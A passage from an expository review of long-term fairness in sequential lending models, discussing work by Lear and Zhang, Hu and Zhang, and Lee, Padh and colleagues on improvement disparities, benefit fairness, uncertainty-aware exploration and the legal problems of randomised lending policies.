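In this example, making the loans equally useful would remove only a fifth of the difference. The environment part, which Lear and Zhang call "spurious", is spurious only in the sense that the bank's policy does not produce it. S may well cause it, for example if employers discriminate.

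The direct part is related to benefit fairness, which gives equal chances to people who would gain equally. If both groups are equally likely to be in states where a loan would help, benefit fairness makes the direct difference zero. Otherwise, benefit fairness can conflict with making that difference zero. Suppose a loan would raise scores by 2 points for half of the first group and a quarter of the second, and would do nothing for anyone else. A bank that lends to exactly the people who would benefit satisfies benefit fairness, but the average gain is 1 point in the first group and 0.5 in the second.

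Lear and Zhang tested their approach in simulated lending, using repayment probabilities estimated from two real loan datasets. Penalising the difference in total improvement reduced that difference more than the rival methods did, and profits were fairly competitive. Adding a penalty for violating benefit fairness tended to lower profits. During training, the direct part changed much more than the delayed part, which suggests that delayed unfairness is harder to remove.

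The results depend on the measure of improvement. The simulations used the cube of the credit level, on the grounds that progress is harder at the top. A rise from level 8 to level 9 then counts more than eleven times as much as a rise from 2 to 3. Someone who gives priority to the worse off would probably want gains at the lower levels to count more. Equal improvement also leaves any initial difference in place, so Lear and Zhang offer a version that adds the starting gap to the total.

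Closing a starting gap may require treating people differently according to S, which many short-term fairness rules forbid. Lear and Zhang cite earlier work in which banning any direct effect of S on decisions hindered long-term fairness. In *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, Hu and Zhang (2022) address this by making short-term and long-term fairness separate constraints, each defined by particular causal paths, and maximising reward subject to both.

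### Learning from loans that nobody made

A bank's choices also determine what it learns. It finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, so a group it has rarely lent to remains hard to assess. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, argue that uncertainty caused by past exclusion should not count against people. They distinguish six sources of uncertainty, including the choice of which existing inequalities to correct and the lack of feedback about refused applicants.

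One of their remedies resembles the upper-confidence-bound rule. The bank adds the margin of error to each applicant's estimated chance of repaying and lends if the total is above its threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, it would refuse an applicant from a familiar group with an estimate of 0.78 ± 0.01 and accept one from an unfamiliar group with an estimate of 0.74 ± 0.08. The second loan is riskier on average, but the bank learns more from it.

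Lee and colleagues compared five methods on simulated loan applications over ten quarters. One method trained the model on estimated results for refused applicants as well as actual results for borrowers. When the data contained historical bias and mismeasured repayments, this method reduced the disparities between groups without lowering total profit. The methods that made exploratory loans, including one that took margins of error into account, performed much like the one that did not explore, so the experiment gives little evidence that exploration itself helped.

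The successful method is also hard to interpret. The paper defines refusing someone who would have repaid as a loss, but the training formula as printed credits the bank with the profit it would have made from the loan. The model can then improve its score just by predicting that refused applicants would repay. These optimistic predictions would help when the records underrate a group, as they did in these simulations, but could be costly when the records are accurate.

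Exploration also raises a legal problem, because two similar applicants may get different answers by chance, and a policy that eventually becomes fair may discriminate until then. Lee and colleagues note that in earlier work by Kilbertus and colleagues, policies that involved chance did not overtake the fixed one until round 50. A bank that updated its policy once a quarter would take more than twelve years to reach that round, and many of the applicants it refused in the first year would never apply again.
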